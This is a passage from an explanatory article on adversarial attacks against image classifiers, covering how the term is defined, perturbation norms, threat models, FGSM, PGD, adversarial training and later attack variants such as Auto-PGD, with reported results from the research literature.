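# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers: the methods, the surveys, and what they say about biological vision

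## Image classifiers and what counts as an adversarial image

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into named categories. An adversarial image is one that someone has made or altered on purpose so that a classifier labels it wrongly. In most published cases, a person looking at the same picture still recognizes the object correctly. The usual example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015), in which a neural network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with high confidence, after a change too faint for anyone to see.

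Research on such images grew quickly after 2013. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, reported that over 3,000 papers had appeared in the three years since their first survey. Much of this work concerns security, since classifiers now help to steer cars and check faces, but some concerns vision itself. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, remark that an image that looks unchanged to people but changes a network's answer points to the limits of the analogy between human perception and machine processing. How widely that inference applies depends on which images count as adversarial, and Gilmer and colleagues found no consistent definition in the literature.

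### From pixel values to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers from 0 to 255, for the brightness of red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes 1/255 the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values.

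Most of the classifiers in this literature are deep convolutional neural networks (DCNNs). Such a network slides small grids of weights across the image, each of which responds to some local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The last layer produces one score, z, for each class. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

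pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network has three classes and gives a picture scores of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for car. Softmax turns these into 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%, so the classifier outputs "cat" with 94.6% confidence. The percentages must add up to 100%, so a network without a "none of these" class divides the full 100% among its classes even when the picture shows nothing at all. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that a picture resembles anything in the training data.

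The loss measures how wrong an answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the right class's share. For the cat above, the loss is 0.055. If the score for dog rose from 2 to 7, the cat's share would fall to 12% and the loss would rise to 2.1.

The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Training uses a similar gradient, taken with respect to the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of a network that outputs 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the picture changes those percentages slightly, so the attacker can see which way to change the pixels. If the network outputs only the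 word "airplane", a tiny change leaves the output the same and the attacker learns nothing.

The experiments repeatedly use three collections of images. MNIST has small grey images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, all in colour and 32 pixels on a side. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, some so narrow ("Chesapeake Bay retriever") that many people could not name them.

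### The discovery of 2013 and what came before it

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network which recognises a photograph can fail to recognise a near copy of it, contrary to what researchers had commonly assumed. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), Szegedy's group wanted to see what deep networks had learned, not to attack them, and so looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, although they had expected the background or the shape of the object to change noticeably.

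One of the networks Szegedy and colleagues studied was AlexNet, whose ImageNet results had drawn computer vision towards deep learning the year before. They took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and used an optimisation method to find a small change to each that would produce a label of their choosing. In the paper's best-known figure, AlexNet labels every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and a fair share of the altered images also fooled other networks.

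Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, one small network mislabelled every digit in the training set after adversarial changes that averaged 0.058. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors on the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the digits. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable to people, a classifier still got about half of them right. The damage therefore depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

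Researchers dispute whether the field began with this paper. Biggio and Roli date it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam e-mail could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Goodfellow (2016) also began a lecture timeline with Dalvi. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, goes back further, citing work by Kearns and Li from 1988.

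The closest rival claim to priority comes from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues published in 2013 (the open copy dates from 2017). They followed the gradient of a classifier's decision function to disguise malicious PDF files, and also demonstrated the method on digits. *AdversariaLib* (2016), a software library, reproduces the digit demonstration by changing a handwritten 3 step by step until the classifier labels it a 7. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow, a co-author of Szegedy's, calls Biggio's and Szegedy's discoveries concurrent. Biggio's paper came out first, but Goodfellow also has an e-mail from 2012 that mentions Szegedy's work.

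### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the clean one, a list with one number for each pixel value. Three norms measure its size in different ways:

- ℓ0 counts how many values changed.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

Experimenters usually choose a norm and set a limit, ε, on the size of the perturbation under that norm. In a very common setting, ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps.

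Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by that whole allowance gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of √(150,528 × (8/255)²), or about 12.2. Turning 49 of the image's 50,176 pixels from black to white gives almost the same ℓ2 length. But this second perturbation is 32 times larger than the first under ℓ∞ and about a thousand times smaller under ℓ0.

None of these norms measures what a picture shows. Goodfellow compared them on MNIST, leaving out the digit 1. Under ℓ2, the closest two images of different digits were a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Covering a 4 with random noise moved it by 4.8, though it was still a 4, so the harmless change was the larger one. Under ℓ∞ the order was right, with the noise at 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits at 0.76.

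According to Goodfellow, the main purpose of the limit ε is to let researchers reuse the clean image's label without paying people to look at every altered image, and was never to hide the attack. ε should therefore be as large as possible without changing the image's true class. Goodfellow calls this setup a toy game that is good for basic research but remote from most practical security problems.

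### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

A threat model specifies these three things. In terms of knowledge, a white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack works without the parameters, by querying the model or using a substitute that the attacker has trained. Vassilev and colleagues add "gray-box" for attacks with partial knowledge, which Akhtar and colleagues count as a restricted kind of white-box attack. The term "black-box" can exaggerate the attacker's ignorance because, as Biggio and Roli point out, anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what kinds of things it classifies.

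On aims, a targeted attack tries to produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Someone who wants to enter a building by fooling its face recognition needs a targeted attack, because most wrong names will not open the door. (Older security papers use "targeted" differently, for an attack on particular inputs or users.)

What the attacker may change varies most. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five situations:

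- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that no person could detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it visibly, as long as it still shows the same thing.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit any image that would pass for a real one.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit any image with the required content, for instance any picture of a cat.
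- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that the requirement for invisible changes, which many papers take for granted, rarely matches a real attacker's situation. Their example of a content-preserving attack is a pirate who crops the stream of a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers can see the cropping but do not mind it.

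### Four definitions and five awkward cases

Definitions of an adversarial image differ largely in how much of a threat model they include. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018), the first broad survey of these attacks, defines it as "a modified version of a clean image that is intentionally perturbed", for example by adding noise, to fool a machine learning system.

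More mathematical definitions set a numerical limit on the change. Equation 1 of the 2021 survey defines the perturbation ρ as one that is smaller than a fixed limit under some norm and makes the model give the image I + ρ a wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject this way. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires that the two images lie within a set distance of each other, that a "ground-truth classifier" representing human judgment puts both in the same class, and that the model is right about the original and wrong about the altered version.

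OpenAI's 2017 definition covers any input that an attacker builds on purpose "to cause the model to make a mistake", whether or not it started as a clean image. Goodfellow, who helped write the definition and coined the term "adversarial examples", later stressed that the change need not be small and that an input can count even if it fails to fool the model.

Akhtar and colleagues found equation 1 too narrow as well, because it leaves out conspicuous patches and wholly synthetic pictures. Their equation 2 starts with the set of images that people see as clean, or would allow to produce the correct label. An adversarial image is one in that set that the model labels wrongly, although it labels the rest correctly.

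The table applies each definition, as worded, to five cases.

| Case | Clean image with noise added (Akhtar and Mian) | Norm-limited change (equation 1) | Designed to cause a mistake (OpenAI) | In the set people accept (equation 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rotated object | Only if "perturbed" includes turning | No | Yes, if someone turned it to cause an error | Yes |
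| Visual illusion made for people | No | No | No, unless a person may stand in for the model | No |
| Ambiguous photograph | No | No | Yes, if someone staged or picked it to cause an error | Unclear |
| Ordinary misclassified photograph | No | No | No | Yes |

A fooling image is a synthetic pattern that a classifier confidently labels as an object, although people see no such object. Only OpenAI's definition covers fooling images, because they have no clean original and people don't see them as belonging to any class. The word "mistake" in that definition still fits awkwardly. A network without a "none of these" class cannot label such a pattern correctly, so the problem is its high confidence in the label it gives.

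Turning a photograph by a few degrees shifts every edge across the pixel grid and changes many pixel values by much more than 8/255. A norm limit therefore rules out small rotations, even though people can still name the object without trouble.

Visual illusions raise the question of whether human mistakes count, or only a model's. OpenAI's post compares adversarial images to optical illusions, but its definition covers only inputs to machine learning models. Gilmer and colleagues note that camouflage and disguise deceive people in much the same way. Equation 2 excludes such cases because it uses human perception as the standard of correctness.

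Goodfellow gives the example of an ambiguous photograph of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading vision model tagged it only as "material". Goodfellow's family could see that it was fruit, and their best guess was an apple, but they weren't sure. Goodfellow counts the picture as adversarial because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. This works because the photographer knew what was in the bag. Equation 2 includes no such outside fact, and it doesn't specify how many viewers must agree.

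Equation 2 does not include intent, so an ordinary photograph meets its condition whenever people recognise it and the model misclassifies it. The survey's glossary excludes such photographs by requiring that someone manipulated the image intentionally.

Failed attempts cause a similar mismatch. The 2021 survey defines the fooling rate as the percentage of adversarial images that the model gets wrong. But under either of its equations, an image is adversarial only if it fools the model, so the rate would always be 100%. Goodfellow gives this as a reason for defining the term by the attacker's intention, a definition that also fits the widest range of attacks.

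### Whether people can have adversarial images

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) planned to show altered photographs to volunteers for a fraction of a second, so they needed a definition of an adversarial image that could apply to people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, they adopted OpenAI's definition and corrected two common misreadings of it.

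A model's answer on an adversarial image should be judged against the correct answer, not against human judgment. If human judgment were the standard, people would be right by definition, and nobody could ever make an adversarial image for humans. Elsayed and colleagues compare this to deciding whether a number is prime. People in a hurry do this badly, and a good model should give the correct answer rather than the human one.

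The change also does not have to be imperceptible, and assuming that it does is the other misreading. If it did, an adversarial image for humans would again be impossible by definition, because an image that changes a person's answer has changed what that person perceives.

The argument about human judgment is slightly weaker than it looks, because it holds only if the same person sets the standard and makes the error, under the same viewing conditions. Someone who glimpses a picture can disagree with someone who studies it, so a definition based on careful human judgment would allow a hurried viewer to be wrong. Elsayed and colleagues rely on a similar gap. They count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave the clean image, and they assume that a small perturbation cannot change the true class. They admit that an altered image is probably no longer a photograph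 of any real scene, and that it is hard to say what object it "really" shows.

A later result challenges that assumption. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within 8/255 on a model that combines several resolutions of each image. The images came from CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Some of the successful attacks changed what people saw. Both human observers and the model overwhelmingly took one altered house for a road, and observers consistently saw a picture of the sea as a mountain. Under Elsayed and colleagues' rule, both the people and the model were wrong about the house, but under equation 2 neither was, because people no longer accept the picture as a house. These are selected examples from very small pictures, where slight changes in brightness can alter much of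 the scene, but they show that 8/255 does not guarantee an unchanged class.

### How often people notice

Many papers describe perturbations of this size as imperceptible. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested that description on 330 people recruited online. They used photographs of birds at 224 by 224 pixels, with perturbations from attacks on two common networks. Each participant saw ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four perturbed with ε at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and judged whether each of the 50 images had been perturbed.

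Participants mostly missed the smallest changes. At 4/255 and above, a majority of the judgments were correct, and at 8/255 the detection rate passed 80%. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks. This conclusion depends on requiring attacks to be invisible, which Elsayed and colleagues reject. A person can also notice a grainy texture without misjudging the bird. The conditions made detection easier too, because participants had seen a strongly perturbed example beforehand, knew what to look for, and saw the same photographs in several versions.

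Other tests give lower figures. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared clean and altered photographs of faces side by side, and at 4/255 they did no better than chance. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which covers attacks on models that handle both pictures and text, participants knew that some images were altered but flagged only 27.4% of them at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

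The pattern of the perturbation probably explains part of the spread. In a second test from the same 2026 paper, ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all with ε = 16/255, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of the two least visible. The participants had been told that half the images were clean, but all 40 were adversarial, so these percentages rank the attacks against each other and do not measure detection. Consistent with this, *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports separate measures of visual distortion and does not describe its perturbations as imperceptible, even at 8/255.

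## Gradient attacks within a fixed limit on pixel change

Many white-box attacks use the gradient to choose a perturbation that changes no pixel by more than a fixed limit ε (an ℓ∞ limit). The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", partly because they wanted to train networks on adversarial images and the earlier optimisation method was too slow for that.

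### One step along the sign of the gradient

Let x be the clean image, y its correct label and J(x, y) the loss. If gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i, a first-order approximation treats the loss near x as a flat slope:

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while no ηᵢ exceeds ε in either direction. Since the limit applies to each pixel value separately, the attacker can choose each ηᵢ without regard to the others. The product gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. The adversarial image is therefore

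x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

and the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. As long as the approximation holds, no other perturbation within the limit does better. A pixel with almost no influence moves just as far as the most influential one, because under ℓ∞ moving it costs nothing extra. Under an ℓ2 limit the pixels share one budget, and the best step is proportional to the gradient itself. Akhtar and Mian list that version as the "Fast Gradient L₂" method.

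For the panda, ε was about one brightness step. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the digits after changes of this size, but a simple linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the test digits. A deep network of a type common at the time mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

### The linearity hypothesis

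A linear classifier shows how changes this small can add up. Suppose it computes a score by multiplying each of an image's 150,528 values by a weight and adding up the results, and that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Changing one value by 8/255 moves the score by about 0.00003. If every change has the sign that pushes the score the same way, the total is

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

With two classes and the standard logistic conversion from score to confidence, that is enough to reduce the classifier's confidence in the right class from 91% to 9%. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel out and move the score by only about √150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012 (one standard deviation). This is nearly 400 times less, although every pixel value changes by the same amount in both cases. The effect of the chosen perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while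 the effect of the random one grows only with the square root of that number.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks fail on adversarial images because they are too linear, since designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. Researchers had previously suspected that the networks were too non-linear. The success of FGSM supported the new proposal, which Akhtar and Mian call the linearity hypothesis, because the method relies on a linear approximation. In one MNIST example, the network's class scores also changed in nearly straight lines as ε increased. A strongly non-linear model, which assigns high confidence only to images near its stored patterns, still misclassified 55.4% of FGSM images, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%.

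Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject this explanation. Their first objection is that the clean image's score also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the perturbation's effect to that score need not change. They trained one linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s on MNIST digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200, which have about fifty times as many pixels. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make 99% of the digits fail, the perturbation needed an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both lengths equal a change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra pixels had not made the classifier easier to fool.

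However, enlarging a digit adds pixels that repeat their neighbours. If the weights were unrelated to the image's content, the clean score would grow only with the square root of the number of pixels, and the perturbation's effect would overtake it. The experiment therefore shows that adding inputs does not always make a classifier more vulnerable, but it does not rule out that this can happen.

Their other counterexample, a linear classifier with no adversarial images, shows that linearity alone is not sufficient to produce them. The left half of each picture is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 pictures of each class, the classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker who starts with a picture from the black class and follows the classifier's gradient turns the right half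 grey and then white. People also find the grey picture halfway between the classes, and they agree with the new label once the right half is white.

Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to the position of the class boundary. Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible images, and the boundary has to separate the classes only within that region. Outside it, the boundary can tilt close to the images without reducing accuracy, so a small change that moves an image out of the region can push it across the boundary. In their experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) reduced this vulnerability.

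Later results are mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents a way to find every point where a network's response bends along a straight line between two images. It reports more bends in the FGSM direction than in a random one, and concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. But a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight, so counting bends does not settle whether the network is approximately linear. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) supports approximate linearity by proving that a small step along the gradient flips the output of fully connected networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so their weakness cannot come from a boundary that tilted during training.

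Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. They suggest the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. In small artificial models, changing superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. In a real image classifier, they tested only one direction and found that training for robustness changed superposition.

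### Many small steps

If the loss were exactly linear within the limit, one gradient step would be optimal and repeating it would not help. In practice, repeating it helps a great deal, which is hard to explain with the linearity hypothesis, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the repeated version as the basic iterative method. It works as follows:

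1. Start from the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip any value that has gone more than ε from the clean image, or outside the range from 0 to 255.
4. Return to step 2, with a new gradient.

As a formula:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

With ε = 8, a pixel value of 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If it has reached 107 and the step size α is 2, the next step takes it to 109 and clipping brings it back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the value to 106. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for ε = 8.

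Both methods raise the loss for the correct class and leave open which wrong class wins. On ImageNet the result is often dull, such as one breed of sled dog in place of another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version that aims at the class the network considers least likely for the clean image, so that a dog might become an airplane. The attacker now computes the loss as if the target were the correct label and tries to lower it, so the plus sign becomes a minus:

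xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y_target)))

The same formula serves for any other target.

A second paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), compared single-step and iterative attacks. With a pixel-change limit of ε = 8, an ordinary ImageNet network labelled 27.2% of the images correctly after one step towards the least likely class, but only 1.8% after the iterative version of the same attack. The untargeted basic iterative method left 26.4% correct.

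The basic iterative method is now usually called projected gradient descent (PGD). "Projection" means moving a point that has left the permitted set back to the nearest point inside it, which for an ℓ∞ limit is the same as clipping. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic iterative method as essentially PGD. The paper's version starts from a random point within the limit instead of from the clean image, and an attacker can run it from several such points and keep the most damaging result.

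Mądry and colleagues also used random starts to explore how the loss varies within the limit, running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart and in almost unrelated directions, but their final losses were nearly the same. From this they conjectured that attacks that use only gradients will not find much better perturbations than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

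### Training against the attack

Adversarial training adds adversarial images to the training set and keeps making new ones as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and on FGSM images. Their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on clean images also fell slightly. Training on random noise of the same size left the FGSM error at 86% to 90%. The linear example suggests that this is because pixel changes with random signs cancel out, so the noise hardly ever produces a difficult image.

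Mądry and colleagues expressed the aim as a single formula, in which θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation:

min over θ of the average, over all training images, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation of an image that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images with the weights fixed, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

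This second step needs justification, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient computed at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied on it anyway, and the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training.

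If the highest loss from any perturbation within the limit is small, none of those perturbations can fool the network. PGD can't establish that the highest loss is small because it only measures the loss at the points it reaches, so resistance to PGD is evidence of robustness but not proof.

The training worked well on MNIST. With ε = 0.3, FGSM had cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network labelled 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 starting points. The training worked less well on CIFAR-10, where accuracy with ε = 8/255 was 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. The networks also had to be large, because small ones trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label.

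### False robustness from one-step training

Training with PGD takes much more computation than ordinary training because each PGD step needs another gradient. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) puts the total at about ten times as much. FGSM needs much less computation than PGD, but a network can learn to resist FGSM attacks without becoming robust more generally.

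Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM images and found that it correctly classified 88.7% of FGSM images with ε = 8, but only 76.6% of clean images. They attributed this to "label leaking". FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and its single step changes the image in such a simple and predictable way that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label, but misclassifies a corresponding adversarial image made without it.

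Training and testing with one step towards the least likely class, which doesn't use the true label, removed the leak. Accuracy under that attack was then a believable 74.5%, again with ε = 8. But accuracy under the iterated version was 3.0%, hardly better than the 1.8% of a network with no adversarial training. Label leaking therefore explains why the FGSM score was higher than the clean one, but not why one-step training fails against iterated attacks. It more likely fails because a single step reaches only a narrow range of perturbations. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training gave no robustness to PGD when ε was large. When ε was small, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM and PGD to find similar images, which made FGSM a reasonable substitute for PGD.

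The failure can also happen suddenly, and researchers now call this catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes a training run in which accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training images). The network kept resisting FGSM throughout, so the failure did not show up in the training loss.

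Researchers keep trying to make one-step training safe because it saves computation. *SORA* (2026) groups the remedies by strategy, including random starting points and step sizes that adapt during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) combines a random start, a penalty on changes in the network's output, and a step that replaces the plain sign of the gradient. This method reached 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and took 1.42 times as much computation as FGSM training. When the same method used the FGSM step instead, one of three training runs collapsed.

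### Versions of PGD in use in 2025 and 2026

Plain PGD is still common. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) evaluates networks with 20 PGD steps of size 0.25ε from three random starts and counts the worst result for each image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss can make a network look more robust than it is.

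Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. It does the same if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. Each step also includes part of the previous move. On adversarially trained networks, including Mądry's own, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with any of seven fixed step sizes. The gains were mostly small, but they show that gradient methods can find better perturbations than PGD does, contrary to a strict reading of Mądry's conjecture.

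The trouble with cross-entropy is that its gradient disappears when a network is extremely confident. Take the classifier from the earlier example, with scores of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for car. Multiplying all three by 100 changes none of its decisions, but cat's share becomes 100% to within the computer's precision. The gradient is then zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein proposed a loss that ignores such rescaling, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

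DLR = −(z_y − largest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the cat this gives −(5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = −0.6, and multiplying all three numbers by 100 doesn't change the result. The value becomes positive only when another class scores higher than the correct one.

Changing the loss function reduced robust accuracy more than changing the step size. Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. With cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best version of PGD and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. With DLR loss, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD fell to 48.5%.

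Auto-PGD with these two losses makes up half of AutoAttack, and both *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) rely on it. The second paper cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computing time.

Newer attacks still mostly change the loss. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Probability Margin Attack, whose loss is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. The first stage of the attack optimizes only one of these two probabilities, switching between them at each restart, and the second stage optimizes the difference. In each stage, the step size falls from 2ε to nearly zero along a cosine curve. On 29 leading robust models, the best of which kept 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the results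 came close to AutoAttack's in about 3% of the running time.

In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a different fault in cross-entropy that appears even when the gradient is usable. In their example, one perturbed version of an image has a probability of 30% for the correct class and 20% for the runner-up, so the attack has failed. A second version has 35% for the correct class but 57% for a wrong class, so the attack has succeeded. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability, so an attack that maximizes it would favor the first version, which has a loss of 1.20 against 1.06 for the second. They compared PGD with other attacks on CIFAR-10 and found failures of this kind on 1.5% to 3% of the images.

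Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) first lowers the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It then lowers the probabilities of the other wrong classes so that the strongest wrong class can overtake the correct one. On CIFAR-10, with a pixel-change limit of 8/255, SDM succeeded on 58.8% of images against a network with standard adversarial training, compared with 57.3% for Auto-PGD and 56.6% for PGD. The gap was wider against a network with a later form of adversarial training, where SDM succeeded on 52.9%, Auto-PGD on 47.7% and PGD on 46.9%. At limits of 16/255 and above, Auto-PGD succeeded slightly more often than SDM against the first network.

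## Searching for the smallest, sparsest or most general perturbation

PGD and its relatives fix the size of the perturbation and raise the loss as far as they can. Another family fixes the wrong label and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls the two families fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack shows whether each image fails at one value of ε, while a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, so a single run shows how many images would fail at any limit.

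A classifier with only two inputs shows the difference. It multiplies the inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose a picture scores 5. A fixed-budget attack that may change each input by up to 0.5 can lower the score by at most 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.5. The score is then 1.5, so the classifier still outputs "cat" and the attack fails.

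The further change needed to reach the boundary depends on the norm. Under ℓ2, the shortest path to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, so the inputs change in proportion to their weights, and the path has length 5/√(3² + 4²) = 1. Under ℓ∞, both inputs change by the same amount, 5/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.71. Under ℓ0, changing one input is enough, and the second needs the smaller change, 5/4 = 1.25.

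| Change to the two inputs | Inputs changed (ℓ0) | Length (ℓ2) | Largest change (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 2 | **1** | 0.8 |
| (−0.71, −0.71) | 2 | 1.01 | **0.71** |
| (0, −1.25) | **1** | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Each change brings the score to exactly zero, but each is the smallest under only one of the three norms. The nearest adversarial image therefore depends on which norm the attacker chooses.

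### The first attack: L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation r that makes the network f give image x a chosen label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Since a label alone provides no gradient, they replaced the condition on it with a loss that falls as the network becomes more confident in l:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

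They solved this with L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The "box-constrained" version keeps every pixel value within its allowed range.

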